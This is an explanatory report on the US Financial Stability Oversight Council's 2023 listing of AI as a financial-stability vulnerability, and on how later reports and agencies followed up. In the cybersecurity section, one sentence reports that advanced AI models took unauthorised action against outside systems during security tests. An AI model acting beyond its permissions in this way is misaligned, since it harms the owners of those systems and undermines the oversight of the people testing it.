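# The Financial Stability Oversight Council's 2023 Annual Report and Its Naming of AI as a Vulnerability

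## How the Council came to list AI as a vulnerability

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC, or the Council) brings together the heads of the US financial regulators to look for dangers to the financial system as a whole. It reports its findings to Congress each year. FSOC's *Annual Report 2023* (2023), which the Council approved on 14 December 2023, listed 14 vulnerabilities, one of which, the use of artificial intelligence in financial services, was new. The AI section, on pages 91 to 93, comes after cybersecurity and before third-party service providers, the outside companies, such as cloud firms, that banks and brokers rely on.

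The Council uses "vulnerability" to mean a feature of the financial system that could cause a disruption or make one worse. It can list something without predicting that it will go wrong. The same list includes the market for US government debt, which the report says held up well that year.

### The Council and its annual report

Congress created the Council in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Before the crisis, each regulator had watched its own banks or markets. Some observers thought the gaps between regulators had kept them from responding as threats built up, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025).

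The Council has ten voting members. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and eight other members head federal agencies: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the Federal Housing Finance Agency and the National Credit Union Administration. The tenth is an independent insurance expert appointed by the President. Five nonvoting members advise the Council: the directors of Treasury's Office of Financial Research and Federal Insurance Office, and three state regulators, one each for insurance, banking and securities. In practice the chair sets the agenda, and the Congressional Research Service observes that the Council's priorities are those of whoever holds the post.

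The Act gives the Council three purposes. It must identify risks to US financial stability, whether they start in large, interconnected financial companies or outside finance. It must promote market discipline by ending any belief among shareholders, creditors and trading partners that the government will cover their losses if such a company fails. And it must respond to emerging threats.

Section 112 of the Act, codified in Title 12 of the U.S. Code, requires the Council to report annually on its activities, significant market and regulatory developments, potential emerging threats, and its recommendations. The chair must then testify on the report before committees of both houses of Congress. Each voting member must also sign a statement to Congress, either declaring that public bodies and private firms are already doing everything reasonable to keep the system stable or saying what more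 they should do. The statement in the 2023 report, which carries the names of all ten voting members, takes the second course and asks that the report's recommendations "be fully addressed."

The Council chooses the annual report's topics through a fairly informal process, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the body that audits federal agencies for Congress, described in *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2023), three months before the AI listing. Work usually starts in the summer, when the Council's small Treasury staff meets each member agency separately to discuss vulnerabilities. Drafts then go through staff committees, and the Council's members comment on possible topics before publication in December. GAO found no written procedures for making the annual report's recommendations beyond what the statute requires.

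### What a listing does in law

Listing AI as a vulnerability does not by itself create a rule or penalise any firm. Its practical effect depends on what the Council and its member agencies do next, and the Council's own powers range from mild to severe.

The Council's mildest tool is coordination. It shares data among its members, sets up working groups, and encourages regulators to deal with problems they already have the authority to address.

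Recommendations come next, and their legal force varies. Those in the annual report are nonbinding and often lack specifics. GAO examined 164 of them, covering six areas of risk between 2015 and 2022, and found that 55 percent did not say who should carry them out. Only 12 gave a specific date or timeline. The Council's staff responded that the agencies help write the recommendations, know which ones they are responsible for, and may already be working on them.

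Only section 120 obliges a regulator to respond. The Council may use it for an activity that could create or increase the risk of serious credit, liquidity or other problems spreading among financial companies or markets, and it must first consult the regulators and invite public comment. Once the Council issues the recommendation, the U.S. Code leaves the agency two courses. It can impose the recommended standards, or similar ones that the Council accepts, or it can explain in writing within 90 days why it will not. So an agency may refuse, but it may not stay silent. (Section 119, under which the Council helps agencies settle disputes over jurisdiction, has no such clause; the statute expressly makes those recommendations nonbinding.)

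The Council has used section 120 once, in 2012, when it proposed recommendations on money market funds for public comment. The SEC wrote its own rule, and as of GAO's 2023 review the Council had gone no further than that proposal, which suggests that no agency has ever faced the 90-day deadline to respond. The Council made its 2023 AI recommendations in the annual report, outside section 120, so no agency had to adopt them or explain why not.

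The Council's strongest power is designation. By a two-thirds vote that includes the chair, it can place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision and stricter standards. It can also designate payment and clearing systems, which then face tougher risk-management rules. It designated eight such systems in 2012, and all eight remain designated. The Council designated four companies, AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife, in 2013 and 2014, and has designated none since. A court threw out MetLife's designation in 2016, and the Council had released the other three by the end of 2018.

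Designation would also be poorly suited to AI. It applies to nonbank financial companies, which are generally those whose business is predominantly financial. A developer that sells models to banks would probably fall outside that definition, even if many banks depended on it.

### The framework of November 2023

Six weeks before it listed AI as a vulnerability, the Council adopted its *Analytic Framework for Financial Stability Risk Identification, Assessment, and Response* (2023), which publicly explains how it judges risk. The framework defines financial stability as the financial system's resilience to events that could impair its ability to handle payments, allocate resources, and otherwise support economic activity. An event becomes a threat when it could "substantially impair" that ability.

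The framework lists eight kinds of vulnerability. Leverage is an old balance-sheet problem, and so is liquidity risk and maturity mismatch, which includes funding long-term assets with money that lenders can soon call back. Interconnections are the exposures that creditors, trading partners and investors have to one another. Operational risks come from cyberattacks and other failures of systems and processes. Complexity or opacity covers firms and markets that outsiders cannot easily see into. Inadequate risk management includes the absence of suitable regulation. Concentration means that a few entities hold the exposures or supply the services, so that nobody could quickly replace one that withdrew. Destabilizing activities, such as trading that sharply raises volatility, count even when they are lawful and deliberate.

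Trouble then spreads through four main channels. The first is exposures, where one party's default causes losses for another. The second is asset liquidation, where hurried sales push prices down and force more sales. The third is the failure of a critical function or service that firms cannot readily replace. The fourth is contagion, which needs no direct tie between firms because investors can see that a healthy firm resembles a failing one and lose confidence in both.

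Some commenters on the April 2023 draft framework wanted numerical thresholds at which a vulnerability would count as a threat. The Council refused because a threshold that is informative in one sector may be irrelevant in another. The framework therefore set no numerical test for adding AI to the list of vulnerabilities or removing it. The framework is not binding, and a later Council can rewrite it. In September 2025, the Council announced that it intended to review the framework.

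The word "vulnerability" has two meanings here. The eight vulnerabilities in the framework are general properties. The 14 in the annual report, including AI, are places in the financial system where such properties appear.

AI could fall under at least four of the framework's eight kinds of vulnerability. Operational risk is the clearest, since a model can fail or leak data like any other system. Concentration would apply if many firms came to rely on a few model suppliers, and the risk would then spread through the loss of a critical service. Destabilizing activities could cover trading models that all sell at once. Complexity or opacity fits less well than its name suggests, because the framework uses the term for tangled legal structures, missing data and business done outside regulated sectors, not for models that nobody can fully explain.

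This sorting is an inference, because the annual report does not arrange AI risks under the framework's headings or trace them through its channels. The executive summary introduces the framework in the paragraph just before the one on AI but does not connect the two. It comes closest when it says that AI's reliance on large datasets and outside vendors brings "operational risks." The Council knew about the framework while preparing the report, since minutes from FSOC (2023) show the framework and an update on the annual report on the agenda of the same closed session on 3 November. The Council did briefly link climate change to the framework. When commenters asked why the framework did not single out climate, the Council replied that losses from climate-related defaults could fall under the interconnections heading and spread through the exposures channel. It gave no similar explanation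 for AI, so readers have to work out how a bad model at one bank becomes a problem for the financial system.

### AI among the 14 vulnerabilities of 2023

The 14 vulnerabilities fall into three groups. The first covers financial risks: commercial real estate, residential real estate, corporate credit, short-term funding markets, digital assets and climate-related risk. The second covers institutions: the banking system, investment funds, central counterparties (which stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee their trades) and insurers. AI is in the third group, on market structure, operations and technology, along with Treasury markets, cybersecurity and third-party service providers.

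AI was far from the Council's main concern in 2023. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank had failed that March after depositors withdrew more than 20 percent of their deposits in a single day. Earlier runs, such as those of 2008, had taken a week or more. First Republic failed soon after. Much of the report deals with the problems those failures exposed: uninsured deposits, rising interest rates, and weak risk management at banks that few had thought large enough to endanger the system. AI was also not among the Council's four priorities for the year, which were nonbank finance, the Treasury market, climate and digital assets.

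Still, the bank runs may have made the Council more willing to take technology seriously. The report attributes the speed of the withdrawals partly to digital banking and social media, and concludes that new technology can change how a very old risk unfolds.

The executive summary attributes the AI listing mostly to growth in the use of AI. Financial firms had been using more AI, including machine learning, for several years. Generative AI tools, which produce new text, code or images from patterns in large datasets, became widely available in early 2023, and the Council thought they might speed up adoption. It added that many AI methods are hard to explain.

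Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen made much the same case to the Council on the day of the vote (*Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen*, 2023). She said uptake of AI "could accelerate" and pointed to President Biden's executive order of 30 October, which called on agencies to promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI. She also spoke of efficiency gains and said firms should apply existing risk-management rules. The Council was acting on a trend, since neither her remarks nor the executive summary gave an example of a disruption that AI had already caused.

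The executive order probably had less influence on the listing than its place in her speech implies. Work on the annual report generally begins in the summer, and the order came out about six weeks before the vote. The report mentions the order when describing rules and standards that bear on AI, but does not give it as the reason for the listing.

The Council voted at the end of a 38-minute public session. According to FSOC's *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2023), Yellen spoke first. Paula Tkac, research director of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, then summarised the vulnerabilities other than AI and climate, which Yellen had already covered. After members commented in turn, all ten voting members approved the whole report in a single resolution. No voting member therefore objected to AI's inclusion strongly enough to oppose the report, but the vote reveals little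 about how worried any of them was.

### What "for the first time" means

In its 2023 annual report, the Council says it identified AI "for the first time" as an "emerging vulnerability." The U.S. Department of the Treasury's press release of the same day, *Financial Stability Oversight Council Releases 2023 Annual Report* (2023), also uses "for the first time" but omits "emerging."

The claim is strictly about listing, and a report can discuss a technology at length without listing it as a vulnerability. Each listed vulnerability gets its own numbered section, its own recommendations, and a promise from the Council to keep monitoring it. Quantum computing is not among the 14 vulnerabilities listed in 2023, although the report gives it a box of more than a page, warns that a quantum computer able to break common encryption could arrive within ten years, and sets out steps that firms can take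 now. The report also mentions AI in passing elsewhere, in a sentence that groups it with hybrid work and the shift away from fossil fuels as changes in the US economy.

Earlier reports could also have discussed machine learning under a broader heading, such as financial innovation, without making the Council's claim false. Financial innovation was one of the six risk areas whose recommendations GAO studied for 2015 to 2022. The Council also removes items from its list. In 2023, when it added AI, it removed the risks tied to LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark, because the markets had finished moving to replacements.

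## The risks the report describes

The AI section is less than three pages long and covers risks to single institutions and their customers. It does not mention herding, in which many firms make the same decision at once. On the day of the vote, SEC chair Gensler (2023) told the Council that AI also raised a concern "at the macro level" beyond those in the report.

### What counts as AI

FSOC defines AI loosely, as machines doing things that people once thought required human intelligence. One type is machine learning, in which a computer learns a task from data instead of following rules written for it. FSOC acknowledges that there is no sharp line between AI and older statistics, and that some regression techniques in use for decades could arguably count as AI. A regression fits a formula to past cases. A bank that has used one since the 1990s to predict from income and debts whether loan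 applicants will miss payments may therefore have been using AI under this definition.

Such a wide definition is a problem because the risks depend heavily on the method. Anyone with some training can read the formula in a small regression, but a large neural network has millions of adjustable numbers or more, too many for anyone to read in the same way.

The Council says financial institutions use AI to detect fraud, serve customers, review documents and decide on consumer credit. Some institutions use it extensively and others sparingly, and use can vary between departments of the same bank. AI could lower costs, improve accuracy and find patterns that simpler methods miss.

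The AI section gives no figures for how many firms use AI or for losses that AI has caused. In the UK, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, reports that the share of surveyed financial firms using AI rose from 58 percent in 2022 to 75 percent in 2024. Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*, gives 86 percent for the next survey, published in October 2026. About 100 firms completed that survey's whole questionnaire, and their answers were self-reported, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. Adoption rates among US firms may well differ, but they are probably rising too.

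### Explainability

Some AI systems are "black boxes", meaning people can see what goes in and what comes out but not how one leads to the other. The Council is concerned that this makes it hard for a bank to judge a system's conceptual soundness, or whether its design makes sense for the job. A reviewer checking a regression can look at the weight on each variable and see if the formula lowers applicants' scores for earning more. With a black box, the reviewer mostly has to run test cases and look at the results. If the system handles one kind of borrower badly and the test cases include nobody of that kind, the bank may find out only after lending to many of them.

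This exposes the bank to model risk, the risk of loss or harm from relying on a model that is wrong or misused. It also leaves customers with decisions that nobody can properly justify to them. The Council holds institutions responsible for dealing with explainability problems and monitoring the quality of the output, while regulators help to ensure that they do. It says that each technique for explaining models has strengths and weaknesses, but it names none of them and gives banks little guidance on how to meet their responsibility.

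The British surveys suggest that the problem has grown, largely because firms buy more of their AI from outside. In 2024, 46 percent of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34 percent said they understood it completely, according to Financial Institutions News. Third-party models were the main reason firms lacked full understanding. By 2026, outside suppliers provided 53 percent of the systems that firms rated most important, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). Only 24 percent of firms said they knew those systems in depth, and 81 percent relied mainly on assurances from the supplier, according to 凤凰网. A bank that relies on such assurances is not making the assessment that the Council asked for. The 34 percent and 24 percent figures come from different questions, so they do not show a trend.

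The research firm FT Longitude surveyed 300 banking executives in 31 countries in June and July 2026, and 63 percent said they would consider a less transparent AI system if it performed better, according to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026). Only 18 percent said their banks had fully working governance for AI models. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI software, sponsored the survey.

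### Bias and fair lending

The Council also worries that an AI system nobody can explain might produce biased results and mask them. US fair-lending law forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and certain other traits, and the Council stresses that the law covers AI models like any other tool. Biased results would harm borrowers who are wrongly refused loans, and the lender may then face legal trouble.

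A good average can hide bias. In a hypothetical example, a lender uses one model for two groups of applicants, and 70 percent of each group would repay a loan.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 200 |
| Would repay | 700 | 140 |
| Would repay, and the model approves | 665 | 98 |
| Would not repay | 300 | 60 |
| Would not repay, but the model approves | 30 | 6 |
| Good payers refused | 35 (5%) | 42 (30%) |
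| Correct decisions | 93.5% | 76% |

The model is right when it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would not. It is right for 935 applicants in group A and 152 in group B, or 1,087 out of 1,200, so its overall accuracy is 90.6 percent. But it refuses good payers six times as often in group B as in group A. This barely affects the overall accuracy because group B supplies only one applicant in six, so a manager who sees only that number would probably be pleased.

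The lender would not learn much from its own loan records either. Of the loans it makes, 4.3 percent go bad in group A and 5.8 percent in group B, which looks roughly even. The 42 applicants in group B whom it refused but who would have repaid do not show up in those records, because nobody finds out what a refused applicant would have done.

The Council expects design, testing and controls to prevent such outcomes. The lender cannot count the good payers it refused, so its test has to compare groups. It can see that it approves 69.5 percent of applicants in group A and 52 percent in group B. That gap is a reason to look further, though it does not prove bias, since real groups may differ in their ability to repay. Explainability matters at the next step, because a lender that cannot see inside the model may know that something is wrong without knowing what to fix. If it can see that the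 model penalises, say, a short credit history, and that short histories are common in group B, it can ask whether the penalty is justified.

More applicants may soon be exposed to this kind of error. In the FT Longitude survey, 10 percent of executives said their banks already let AI make autonomous credit or risk decisions at scale, and 76 percent expected this within five years, EconoTimes reports. These figures don't measure how often the models are biased.

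### Data quality, provenance and overfitting

Data shapes AI models more than it shapes traditional ones, in which a person usually decides beforehand which variables to include and how. A mistake in the data can therefore end up in the model's structure, where it is harder to spot than a wrong entry in a spreadsheet. AI also uses more data, which may come from a wider range of sources and may consist of documents instead of tables. Some systems must also process data more often.

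The Council calls for controls on data quality, suitability, security, privacy and timeliness. A firm that builds and runs its own models also needs controls on provenance, so that it knows where its training data came from and that it has legal permission to use it. When a firm gives data to an outside company's model, the controls have to protect sensitive information about customers and the business. Poor controls could hurt customers if their details leak, and the firm if it trained a model on data it had no right to use.

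Overfitting is a separate problem that can arise even when every record is accurate. An overfit model follows its training data so closely that it learns accidents along with real patterns. If many borrowers in one town defaulted because a factory closed, an overfit credit model might treat that town's postcode as a lasting sign of danger and reject sound borrowers there years later. Modellers usually test for overfitting by holding back some data and checking how well the model predicts it. This helps less if the held-back cases come from the same unusual period.

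The shift to buying AI systems has probably made provenance harder to check since 2023. A bank can keep records for a model it trained, but for a model it bought, it depends on what the supplier will disclose. The British figures suggest that most firms do not look far beyond those disclosures.

### Generative AI

The Council treats generative AI as a fast-growing type of machine learning with some problems of its own. The best known is "hallucination," in which a model produces a false but convincing statement. A generative model can put one wrong figure in a well-written paragraph, which is harder to notice than the absurd number an older model may return when it fails. The Council concludes that checking such output may take an expert. If so, a bank that uses generative AI to save experts' time will lose some of that saving to checking.

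Some generative models also give different answers to the same or similar prompts. This weakens testing, because a model that answers a question correctly once may not do so again. It also means that two customers with the same question may get different advice. Users may not know which sources a model drew on or how it weighed them. The Council says that proper data governance may not be possible when a financial institution does not fully understand or control the underlying dataset. The section has just called data controls vital to sound AI use, yet it offers no solution to this problem.

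For managing AI risk in general, the section cites the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, released in January 2023. Organisations can use this voluntary framework to build trustworthiness into the design, use and evaluation of AI.

Three years after the council's report, Central Banking's *Over 90% of Japan’s financial institutions use GenAI* (2026) reported that more than 90 percent of financial institutions in a Bank of Japan survey used generative AI, and that most called it usable but in need of improvement in all areas. The survey recorded opinions, so it cannot show whether errors have become rarer.

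Firms' uses of the technology have changed more clearly. The 2023 section assumes that a model produces something for a person to read. Many firms now also use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions, such as looking up records and updating them. An agent's mistake can take effect before anyone has read it. Most firms in the 2026 British survey had kept the riskiest decisions for people. According to 凤凰网, 80 percent of firms had deployed agents, but only 2 percent gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year.

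It is less certain that banks can step in when something goes wrong. A study by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software, found most banks unprepared to stop a misbehaving model or report its failure, according to Crosman's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (2026). In October 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, called on banks to oversee AI agents more closely, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

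### Outside suppliers and the ION attack

The AI section discusses suppliers mainly as companies that handle a bank's data. The report's separate section on third-party service providers covers the wider danger that a supplier might fail. A bank that hires an outside company loses some direct control over the work, and one company's failure can affect all its customers at once.

Unlike its AI section, the report's discussion of cloud computing includes figures. FSOC cites a 2023 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, which found that 98 percent of financial organisations used some form of cloud computing, up 7 percentage points from 2020, and that 59 percent stored or processed regulated banking information in the cloud. Customers' own mistakes, such as setting access controls wrongly, cause many cloud breaches, and FSOC quotes a 2019 estimate by the consultancy Gartner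 that human error accounted for up to 95 percent of them. Banks also have trouble supervising their cloud providers. Treasury found in February 2023 that providers gave them too little information to do it well.

The report's main case study of a supplier failure is ION, an Irish company that makes software for financial markets. On 30 January 2023, hackers attacked it with LockBit ransomware, which locks a victim's systems until the victim pays. The attack did not involve AI. It disabled software that brokers used to process trades in cleared derivatives, meaning contracts such as futures that a central counterparty guarantees. Of about 60 futures brokers registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), 16 used the software.

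The next morning those brokers stopped receiving trade data from the exchanges. Their staff had to match and settle trades by hand and calculate margin, the collateral traders must post against losses. The CFTC published its weekly report on traders' positions late because some firms could not supply accurate data on time. ION did not restore most of its services until 19 February, nearly three weeks after the attack. The brokers still met their margin obligations on time, and no firm defaulted.

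ION, a supplier that few people outside the industry had heard of, disrupted more than a quarter of the country's futures brokers overnight. The damage went no further because most brokers used other software, the central counterparties did not use ION's product and could help, and the affected firms still had people who could do the work manually. Dependence on an AI supplier might be harder to escape, although this is an inference that the case did not test. A broker can match trades by hand for three weeks, but a lender that has replaced most of its underwriters with a bought model may have few people left who can take over.

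Dependence on suppliers has increased since then, at least in Britain. Third-party systems made up 17 percent of AI uses at UK financial firms in 2022 and a third in 2024, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. 凤凰网 reports that in the 2026 survey, three suppliers accounted for 79 percent of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. A faulty update at one of these suppliers could reach many firms on the same day.

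### Cybersecurity

The AI section mentions cyber risk in a single phrase, without explaining it. The Council's main discussion of cybersecurity, on pages 86 to 88, does not mention attackers who use AI. It comes closest on page 88, where the Council supports a working group studying whether financial firms' own use of AI could create new weaknesses. But at the meeting where the Council approved the report, Gensler said that bad actors could use AI to deceive people in the markets.

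The report explains how a cyberattack could threaten the whole financial system. Customers who no longer trust a bank to keep their money and data safe may withdraw in large numbers. If attackers corrupt a clearing house's records, its users may disagree about who owns what and stop trading. If a major bank or exchange goes offline, the disruption can quickly spread to others. The Council also describes "ransomware as a service," in which criminals rent out ready-made attack software. This lets people with little technical skill carry out attacks, and the Council does not describe AI as playing a part in it.

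By August 2026, regulators saw AI as adding much more to these risks. Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, warned about frontier AI, the most capable models, in a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. He called its effect on cyber risk the most immediate concern (FSB, 2026). He wrote that such models might change the "speed, scale and economics" of that risk and so undermine confidence across the market, especially because a few service providers support so many firms. *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the letter at length.

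Speed matters because the financial sector has been slow to respond even to ordinary attacks. FSOC noted that when ransomware hit the US brokerage arm of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China in November 2023, nearly 12 hours passed before the industry's emergency response group first met. Scale and economics matter because an attacker who once had to choose a few targets may be able to afford to attack many. Bailey told firms to prepare for disruption at several institutions at once and to be able to rebuild critical systems on empty machines ("bare metal").

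Evidence supported the warning. Digital Watch's *UK financial regulators highlight operational risks linked to frontier AI* reports that in May 2026 the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the UK Treasury said current models might already outperform skilled practitioners at some cyber tasks. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* reports that advanced models had also taken unauthorised action against outside systems during security tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. None of this amounted to a financial crisis. At the end of August, software companies were issuing more security fixes, but observers had not yet seen attackers exploit the newly disclosed flaws on a wide scale.

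AI can also help defenders, and Bailey said the FSB was examining how financial firms could safely use frontier models for defense. But finding flaws faster means more urgent fixes, and a bank that installs them without enough testing can cause an outage. The letter warned of operational problems if firms' testing and recovery could not keep up.

Bailey's letter also warned that a sharp fall in the prices of AI-related assets could spread losses between markets and countries. Investors had pushed up those prices, often with borrowed money, and AI companies and large cloud providers had invested in one another, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a legal news site. This danger does not depend on financial firms using AI, and the Council's 2023 AI section, which concerns AI as a tool of finance, does not consider it.

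## What the report recommended and what agencies did

### The AI recommendations

The Council's recommendations on AI take up one paragraph on page 93 of the 2023 report. FSOC recommends monitoring the rapid developments in AI, including generative AI, so that oversight keeps up with or stays ahead of new risks while allowing for efficiency and innovation. To that end, it recommends that financial institutions, market participants and regulators build the expertise and capacity to monitor how firms use AI and spot risks early. It also notes that existing requirements and guidance "may apply to AI." These include general risk-management requirements, which would cover any technology, and established rules for particular activities such as fair lending. The Council also supports the work on AI and quantum computing by the G7 Cyber Expert Group, which coordinates cybersecurity policy among the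 G7 countries.

A few lines earlier, the Council states more firmly that existing requirements and guidance "also apply" to AI, but it does not explain the difference. The firmer wording suits fair-lending law better than it suits guidance, which agencies can withdraw or narrow at any time, as the banking agencies did in 2026.

The paragraph contains no deadline, proposal for a new rule or request for data. The monitoring recommendation does not name an agency to carry it out, so it would be hard to show that anyone had failed to do so.

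The Council went further on short-term funding markets in the same report, saying its members should develop proposals to collect data wherever missing data prevented close monitoring. Treasury's Office of Financial Research began one such collection in December 2024, covering a type of short-term secured loan that financial firms arrange directly with each other. Regulators had never had a timely view of that market. The new data showed that an average of about $5 trillion in these loans was outstanding each day, according to FSOC's *2025 Annual Report* (2025). A similar collection for AI could have shown how many US firms use it, what they use it for, and who supplies it.

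### The request to Congress on suppliers

The Council was much more specific about third-party service providers. It asked Congress to give the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) and other relevant agencies adequate powers to examine the suppliers of the firms they regulate and to take enforcement action. FHFA oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and NCUA supervises credit unions. Regulators' powers over suppliers vary, and the ION attack had just shown how much trouble one supplier could cause.

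The Council was still asking Congress to give FHFA the requested powers in December 2025, which implies that no such law had passed. By then it had dropped NCUA from the request because, according to an FSOC endnote, NCUA had decided it "may have sufficient authority" to monitor supplier risks through information-sharing agreements.

This arrangement is weaker than the one the Council had wanted. Such agreements can let NCUA see what others have found at a supplier, but they do not clearly let it send in its own examiners or order the supplier to fix a fault. Credit unions may need the help more than large banks do, because small institutions have less bargaining power with suppliers and fewer staff to check the suppliers' work.

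### Monitoring and expertise in 2024

The recommendations to monitor AI and build expertise led to a good deal of activity in 2024. On 6 and 7 June the Council held a conference on AI and financial stability with the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation. Participants came from government, industry, universities, nonprofits and trade associations, according to the Brookings Institution's *AI and financial stability*. Sandra Lee, the Treasury official who led the Council's staff work, began her remarks with the 2023 listing and repeated its recommendations (Lee, 2024, *Remarks by Deputy Assistant Secretary for the Financial Stability Oversight Council*).

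Treasury also published a request for information that year on the uses, opportunities and risks of AI in financial services. It released a report on the responses, *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*, in December. A separate Treasury report on AI-specific cybersecurity risks found gaps in how financial institutions managed them.

The clearest result is in FSOC's *2024 Annual Report*, which the Council approved on 6 December 2024. The Council again named AI as one of 14 vulnerabilities. The AI section repeats the 2023 concerns about explainability, data and bias, and adds system-wide risks. If several institutions rely on the same vendor, similar data or the same assumptions, their models may reach the same conclusions about credit or trading. The Council warned that the resulting herding could make markets more volatile and worsen funding shortages during a crisis.

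Suppose ten lenders buy the same credit model, and it lowers its ratings for restaurants after a bad quarter. Each lender's decision to lend less to restaurants may look prudent on its own, but all ten now refuse restaurants that could normally have refinanced with a competitor. More restaurants default as a result, and the model's forecast comes true partly because all the lenders used it.

The 2024 section also describes how an error at a widely used vendor could spread through the financial system, and how attackers could tamper with data that many firms use to train their models. Small banks and credit unions are more exposed because they may lack the expertise to understand a vendor's methods. Poor explainability is also a system-wide problem because regulators may struggle to see how complex models at different firms are connected.

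It is hard to know how much of this came from the 2023 recommendations. The Council had an AI working group in 2024 that identified risks and assessed their possible effects, and SEC chair Gensler had raised system-wide risk on the day of the 2023 vote. Still, the Council understood the problem better after a year of study. Its new recommendations improved less. They named the member agencies to do the monitoring, but again included no deadline, data collection or proposed rule.

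### The change under Bessent

Scott Bessent became Treasury Secretary, and therefore chair of the Council, in January 2025. The annual report that the Council approved on 11 December 2025 has four areas of focus, each with recommendations, instead of a list of vulnerabilities. These areas are the Treasury market, cybersecurity, bank regulation and AI. A separate part covers other developments to monitor, such as commercial real estate and investment funds.

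The AI section is titled "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Promote Financial Stability," and most of it concerns benefits. FSOC cites estimates that generative AI raises individual workers' productivity by 12 to 56 percent. Lenders could use AI to assess cash-flow records and lend to people with little or no credit history. Regulators could also benefit. One member agency used machine learning to find likely errors in firms' filings, which saved a lot of manual checking. The section has one paragraph on risks, plus a warning that small banks may come to depend on AI tools they do not fully control.

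The table compares the AI sections of the three annual reports.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's place in the report | One of 14 vulnerabilities | One of 14 vulnerabilities | One of four areas of focus |
| Explainability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bias and fair lending | Yes | Yes | No |
| Herding | No | Yes | No |
| Many firms relying on a few AI vendors | No | Yes | No |
| Exposure to highly valued AI companies | No | No | Yes |

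The Council also set up a new AI working group with a broader mandate than the earlier one. The group will look for ways AI can make the financial system more resilient and for uses that regulators themselves could adopt. It will also monitor risks to financial stability from AI inside and outside finance, and give firms and officials a place to identify regulations that hold back the responsible adoption of AI.

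Bessent defended the new approach to the Senate Banking Committee. He said the Council had described nearly every major market and sector as a vulnerability in past reports, and that the new structure was "tuning out the white noise" (Bessent, in *Statement from Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent*). He also said regulators who try to remove all risk may get "the stability of the graveyard," and argued that economic growth is a source of stability because it strengthens the finances of households, businesses and banks.

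The complaint about noise has some merit, because a list of 14 vulnerabilities that includes a well-functioning Treasury market does not help a busy regulator decide what to do first. The growth argument can also apply to AI, since a bank that is slow to adopt better fraud detection may be less safe. The 2025 recommendations also assign the work to a named group, which the 2023 ones did not.

But the noise argument does not explain the changes to the AI section. AI remained a topic and arguably became more prominent, going from one of 14 topics to one of four. The Council dropped particular risks that it had described only a year earlier, and the 2025 report does not argue that they had become less likely. Herding is also the kind of risk that firms are least likely to deal with themselves. A bank choosing a model will consider whether it works, but has little reason to care that many competitors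 have bought the same one. Congress created the Council largely to watch for such problems.

The working group's two jobs may conflict. A requirement that independent staff test a model before a bank uses it could count as a safeguard, or as an obstacle because it will slow adoption. The group has to decide which, and its instructions include no method for deciding.

The 2025 report improves on the 2023 one in some respects. Its cybersecurity section describes how criminals use AI to write malicious code and impersonate trusted people. The report also advises financial institutions to monitor their exposure to AI-related companies, whose valuations depend on expectations of strong future earnings. Eight months later, Andrew Bailey of the Financial Stability Board gave similar warnings about cyberattacks and AI asset prices.

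### The roundtables of 2026

The Council's main public activity on AI in 2026 was the AI Innovation Series, a set of roundtables run with Treasury's AI Transformation Office. The series was meant to bring together financial institutions, technology firms, regulators and experts to find the most valuable uses of AI and practical ways to expand them safely. The first roundtable, on 4 March, covered strategy and governance, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series*. The other planned themes were cybersecurity and risk management, financial stability, and how firms get value from AI.

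At a closed meeting on 15 July 2026, Treasury staff briefed the Council on four roundtables, presented the work of the AI working group, and discussed what AI might mean for jobs and capital markets. The U.S. Treasury's *Readout* (2026) lists these topics but gives no conclusions, so it offers little evidence of whether the group has found risks, obstacles or both.

At the same meeting, staff described their plans for the 2026 annual report. The Council approved its previous three reports between 6 and 14 December, so it had probably not yet approved this one at the start of December 2026. The 2026 report will be the first chance to see whether the Council discusses herding and vendor concentration again.

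### Model risk guidance and its revision

The most important test of the Council's statement that existing guidance may apply to AI was the banking agencies' guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued that guidance in 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted a version in 2017. The guidance asked banks to keep an inventory of their models, have people other than the developers check each one, and compare each model's predictions with what later happened.

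For example, a bank's model might predict that 3 percent of a group of loans will default. Before the bank uses the model, independent reviewers check the data and the reasoning. If 5 percent of the loans have defaulted a year later, the bank has to work out why, and perhaps fix or replace the model. This process also gives examiners something to inspect.

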